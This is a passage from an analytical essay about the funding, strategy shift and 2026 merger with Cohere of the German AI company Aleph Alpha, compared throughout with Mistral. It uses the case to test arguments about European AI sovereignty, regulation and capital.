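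Some of Mistral's money may also have been debt. Shortly before the December round closed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Mistral Nears $2 Billion Valuation With Andreessen Horowitz Backing* reported that Nvidia and Salesforce would contribute 120 million euros as convertible debt, a loan that can later turn into shares. The round was then expected to total about 450 million, and the details were still changing. If the final 385 million included all of that debt, Mistral raised 370 million euros in equity that year. Its equity was therefore between 3.4 and 4.5 times the equity in Aleph Alpha's Series B, depending on how much of the debt was included in the final round.

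Share prices differed just as much. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst on Mistral AI’s €385 Million Series A Funding* (2023) puts Mistral's value at two billion euros, including the new money, so investors paid 385 million euros for the equivalent of about 19% of the company. If Knüwer's source was right, Aleph Alpha sold a similar stake for little more than a quarter of that amount.

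Mistral got these terms largely from investors outside Europe, who supplied most of the money for its second round (The Next Web, 2023). The American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz alone was in talks to supply 200 million euros. Aleph Alpha had put German investors first and raised less equity. It may not have had the same offers, so the comparison doesn't prove that its preference was the reason. But it does show that European ownership can be an awkward goal for a company that needs a lot of capital quickly.

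### What the round says about premise 4

The EU was still negotiating its rules for foundation models when Aleph Alpha announced its Series B. Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December, and Mistral announced its second round three days later. Investors were therefore willing to back two European model developers while strict rules were a real possibility. This counts against the strongest version of premise 4, that the draft alone would scare investors away.

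Most of the Aleph Alpha package, however, is weak evidence about venture capital. A foundation that wants to build up Heilbronn was unlikely to send its 300 million euros to California because of an EU law. The companies behind the 60 million in orders do business in Europe and would have to obey the AI Act whichever supplier they chose. Strict rules might even have made Aleph Alpha more attractive to them, since it advertised regulatory compliance as one of its strengths.

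The remaining 110 million euros was equity. Some of it came from venture funds such as UVC Partners, but nobody has published how much came from funds and how much from corporations. The timing weakens the evidence further, because *Handelsblatt* described the planned round on the day the open letter appeared, so at least some investors were already close to a decision.

Mistral's December round is a better test, because venture funds led it and could have put their money elsewhere. General Catalyst and La Famiglia both took part, according to Mukherjee (2023), so zu Fürstenberg's fund and its future owner were still investing in a European model developer after she had warned that others would stop. Their investment doesn't really contradict her warning. Mistral was lobbying for changes to the Act with the French government's support, and its investors may have bet that the final rules would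 be milder than Parliament's draft.

Andrulis made a narrower complaint about regulation in a written statement to the German parliament. He said that customers were already anticipating the AI Act's requirements in contract negotiations before the law took effect, which considerably increased his company's work, and that European developers had to manage this with far less money than their competitors. He had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but his complaint supports Ringe's point that regulation burdens start-ups more than companies like Google. A start-up can lose customers who fear future rules even if no investors leave Europe.

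## Aleph Alpha's retreat from frontier models and what it shows about the argument

At the end of August 2024, less than ten months after Andrulis and Habeck presented the Series B in Berlin, Aleph Alpha stopped trying to outperform models from companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Bergen reported a week later that the company planned to keep developing language models, but that they were no longer the centre of its commercial plans. Its main product was now PhariaAI, software that customers could use with models from any developer, including Aleph Alpha's rivals.

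### How PhariaAI works

Aleph Alpha called PhariaAI an "operating system for generative AI". The software connects an organisation's staff to one or more language models. An official who wants to search documents or draft an email works in PhariaAI's interface, and a model in the background produces the text. If a better model appears, the customer should be able to switch to it and keep the tools that staff have learned to use.

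Baden-Württemberg, Aleph Alpha's home state, was an early customer. Its government used Aleph Alpha's model for one part of the system and a Mistral model for another. Aleph Alpha could therefore earn money from a contract even when a competitor supplied one of the models.

The company kept to this course. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, describes it as a developer of small language models for businesses and government agencies. Small models need less computing power, so customers can more easily run them on their own machines. Aleph Alpha also writes tests for each customer's task and helps deploy the finished model. This is the kind of applied AI zu Fürstenberg recommended in October 2024, although Aleph Alpha still trains some of the models itself.

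### The reasons Andrulis gave

"Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. He blamed the industry's concentration in a few rich companies and the expensive contest for computing power that followed. Several American start-ups had also dropped ambitious plans, after their founders took jobs at Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

Aleph Alpha's sales were also poor. It had forecast sales of 5.9 million euros for 2023 but made just under one million. Its loss for the year was 18.9 million euros, according to accounts *Capital* had seen. That loss is normal for a young AI company, but missing a sales forecast by more than 80% is a bad sign.

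Business had improved by September 2024. People familiar with the finances told Bergen that annual recurring revenue (income from continuing contracts, scaled to a full year) was around 20 million euros. Andrulis put the number of customers at 30 to 40. Some of the growth may have come from orders that shareholders had promised in 2023, so it is unclear how much customers other than shareholders were buying.

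Aleph Alpha was probably not about to run out of money. The 110 million euros of equity from its Series B was almost six times its 2023 loss, though costs must have risen as the staff grew from about 60 to 200. It had enough money to continue as a software company, but too little to keep up with OpenAI.

Andrulis did not name regulation among his reasons, although the AI Act had become law that same month and he had already complained to the German parliament about the extra work it caused. The insiders Bergen interviewed didn't blame regulation either. Ludwig Ensthaler of 468 Capital, Aleph Alpha's first investor, saw an advantage in Germany's demanding rules on data and compliance, because he thought the company was "best positioned to cater to those needs". The retreat therefore gives almost no support to premise 4, that strict rules drive companies and capital away.

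### Too little capital, poor management or a sensible choice

If Aleph Alpha failed for lack of capital, its history counts against the part of premise 3 that says Europe can fund competitive models. If it failed because of bad management, a better-run company might still have succeeded. If applied AI was the better business, the retreat may not have been a failure.

There is plenty of evidence of bad management. Several insiders said that the months around the Series B were turbulent and that the leadership argued about whether to launch a chatbot, expand abroad or accept Intel as an investor. According to people familiar with the matter, investors considered looking for a new chief executive before deciding to hire a chief operating officer. Retterath, the board's chairman, denied that the directors had considered replacing Andrulis. German journalists later reported product delays, customer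 complaints and departures of senior staff. In the ten months after the Series B, Mistral released several models, while Aleph Alpha released no notable update to Luminous.

Andrulis also concentrated on German companies and agencies, although some of his staff wanted to sell abroad. Germany accounted for 90 to 95% of the business. The market researcher IDC expected German-speaking countries to account for less than a third of Europe's spending on computing and software by 2026. Thomas Odenwald, who left after four months as a vice president, said many German businesses were slow to decide and reluctant to take risks. If he was right, the established industrial companies that zu Fürstenberg counts among Europe's strengths can be difficult first customers.

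Political attention made matters worse. After the Series B, *Handelsblatt* put Andrulis on its cover and told all of Europe to hope for his success. Ensthaler reacted with "Is this a joke?" He was impressed by the company's progress but did not think it had earned such coverage. Aleph Alpha had become a national champion although it had about 60 employees and hardly any sales.

Aleph Alpha's shortage of equity was partly its own choice. Andrulis told Bergen that the Series B was oversubscribed, meaning that investors had offered more than the company accepted. He preferred backers who imposed no "strategic limitations". The round therefore does not prove that 110 million euros was all Europe could have supplied, but an extra 50 or 100 million would hardly have paid for a long contest with OpenAI.

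The change of strategy was probably right. Adrian Locher, a partner at the Berlin venture firm Merantix, thought that highly specialised industry applications could do well in Europe, and that Aleph Alpha did not have to become the "OpenAI of Europe" to succeed. By mid-2024 the company had an ageing model and a small home market, and spending its remaining equity on one large training run would have been reckless. Management seems the best explanation for why Aleph Alpha fell so far behind Mistral, but it doesn't explain why Mistral also trails the American companies.

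### What Mistral's survival adds

Mistral kept building models and attracting investors. Its valuation reached $6 billion in June 2024, two months before Aleph Alpha's retreat. In September 2026 it raised three billion euros, about 27 times the equity in Aleph Alpha's Series B. BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) calls Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere the only leading AI labs outside the United States and China.

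That ranking says more about how few competitors there are than about Mistral's models, which remain well short of the frontier.

Europe has therefore shown that it can keep a serious model developer in business for several years, with a good deal of foreign capital. This supports a weak version of premise 3, in which "competitive" means good enough for many customers. The strong version is that Europe builds models as good as any in the world, and neither Aleph Alpha nor Mistral has done that, despite very different management and funding. Two cases are not many, and Mistral may yet catch up, but Aleph Alpha's mistakes can't fully explain why Europe has fallen short so far.

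Governments are helping Mistral find customers. According to BMDS, the German digital ministry, Germany and France planned a joint programme with Mistral and SAP for AI in public administration. Ministers from both countries would chair its board, and a binding agreement was due by mid-2026. The programme is open to other European providers.

### The merger with Cohere

By the time of the merger, Andrulis had given up his post and Schwarz Group had increased its influence. Ilhan Scheer was one of two chief executives. Weinbach, the other founder, had stayed on in research.

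Cohere, based in Toronto, sells language models and workplace software to companies and governments. Its main Command models are openly available, and its revenue reached $240 million in 2025, according to Deutscher. In February 2026, the Canadian and German digital ministers launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance at the Munich Security Conference (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Ten weeks later, on 24 April, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced that they would join forces. Fortune (2026) described this as part of a wider effort by "middle powers", from France to South Korea, to create alternatives to American and Chinese technology.

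Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the agreement on 16 September. The combined company will be called Cohere and will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and more than 1,000 employees. Heidelberg will remain as a research centre. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder, will stay in charge, while Scheer will become chief operating officer and Weinbach chief research officer. The companies call the deal a merger, but a source familiar with it told BetaKit that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha. The German news agency dpa also considers it a takeover in practice.

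Reports in April valued the combined company at about $20 billion. Claw Times, a little-known site, relays a report by The Next Web that Cohere's shareholders would get roughly 90% of it and Aleph Alpha's roughly 10%. If that is right, Aleph Alpha's shareholders would receive stock worth about $2 billion, some four times what Knüwer's source implied the company was worth in 2023. Sales alone hardly justify that price. Cohere was presumably also paying for Aleph Alpha's researchers, its access to German public authorities and the goodwill of Schwarz Group, which promised to invest 500 million euros in the combined company.

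Schwarz later led Cohere's next large funding round, its Series E. Cohere announced a first instalment on 29 October and hopes to raise up to seven billion Canadian dollars in total, or about 4.7 billion euros. According to *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value* (Dina, 2026), Canada's government agreed to contribute up to $1.14 billion. If Cohere raises the full amount, a little under a quarter of it would come from Canadian taxpayers. Mistral's latest investors also included public bodies. Even the strongest model developers outside the United States and China now rely partly on state funding, which the open letter of 2023 did not ask for.

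In September the merger needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it before the end of the year. On 26 November dpa still described it as agreed, not completed.

### Kolibri

Aleph Alpha released a new language model, Kolibri, on 3 October 2026, less than three weeks after signing the agreement. The model handles German and English and can carry out tasks in several steps. According to dpa-AFX, Aleph Alpha intends it for public administration and industry.

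Kolibri is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a component that selects a few of them to process each piece of text. Running the model therefore takes less computation than its total size would suggest, which suits an authority that wants to use its own limited hardware.

Kolibri is also an open-weight model. Aleph Alpha published its trained parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them, including for profit. The 2023 arrangement had promised free access only for research and education. The difference matters more now that the company is being sold, because neither Cohere nor any later owner can take Kolibri away from someone who has already downloaded it, though a new owner could decide not to train a successor.

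Kolibri fits the strategy Aleph Alpha adopted in 2024, when it stopped competing to build the best model but kept training models. Kolibri also shows that people in Heidelberg still know how to build a model, the skill Europe would need if it lost access to foreign ones.

### The importance of the best models and the danger of dependence

Premise 1 is about the prosperity of whole regions, so one company's sales are not enough to settle it. Andrulis's remark about European language models suggests that customers would not pay much for a model just because it was European. Baden-Württemberg was content to combine models from two suppliers, neither of them at the frontier. Both points fit zu Fürstenberg's later view that Europe can gain by applying AI well. But Luminous was not one of the world's best models by 2024, so its weak sales are weak evidence of what owning the best one would be worth.

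As for premise 2, few customers in 2024 had a pressing reason to fear losing access to American models. Cohere's recent growth is a slightly better indication of what customers will pay for independence. The company says that its recurring revenue rose by more than 165% in the year to September 2026 and that its number of customers grew twentyfold, to 300. But only the last few months of that period came after the American export controls of June, and AI companies in general were growing fast.

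Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* cites a McKinsey forecast that demand for sovereign AI will make up nearly $600 billion of a market worth more than $1 trillion a year. Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology division, sells sovereign AI services. The forecast also depends heavily on what counts as sovereign. A hospital that wants its records kept in Germany, for example, may not care who owns the software company.

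### Which kinds of control the merged company offers

Customers of the merged company would have good control over their data. BÖRSE ONLINE reports that they can run Cohere's technology in a private cloud, on their own machines or in a network cut off from the internet, and that it doesn't depend on the large American data-centre operators. Schwarz Group will supply computing power through its cloud service, StackIT, and is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips, according to CFi.CN (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Aleph Alpha already offered much of this control before the merger, so customers don't lose any control over their data.

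Protection from foreign law is less certain. According to Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* (2026), Aleph Alpha wants to serve organisations that won't leave control of their AI to one company or one legal system. Having two headquarters makes the company less dependent on one government's favour, but it also means that either government could restrict what it does. Like Mistral, Cohere can't be controlled by a simple order from Washington, but Canadian law is still foreign law to a German customer. Because Germany and Canada are on good terms, most customers will reasonably regard this as a small risk. The chips in the new data centre will most likely be American in any case.

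Europe's ability to build models may even improve. Gomez told dpa that Cohere intends to compete at the technological frontier, which Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to do, and Weinbach will direct research for the whole company. But Cohere has also promised to invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, so some of its most important work may take place there.

Aleph Alpha put German investors first in 2023, but three years later it agreed to join Cohere, which will almost certainly not be European-owned. Bloomberg's figures, which Dina reports, value Cohere at $20.5 billion before the new investment and put the full round at up to $5 billion. If Cohere raises the full amount, the $600 million that Schwarz had committed would buy about 2.4% of the company. If Aleph Alpha's shareholders do get 10%, the new shares would dilute their stake to about 8%. Schwarz may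 have invested more, since Cohere has not disclosed the individual sums, and some of Cohere's earlier investors may be European, but European investors are still very unlikely to hold a majority.

The German government has tried to secure some influence over Cohere without buying much of it. It will take a stake for a symbolic one euro, with extensive special rights, as Knauth (2026) reports in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*. In return, Cohere has agreed to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany and to help make the country more competitive in AI. The government is also considering a larger stake. A spokesman for the digital ministry spoke of concrete guarantees for digital sovereignty, but did not mention a right to block a sale. Such a right could soon matter, because industry observers told dpa that the Series E might prepare Cohere for a stock-market listing, according to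 the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, after which its shares could be traded daily.
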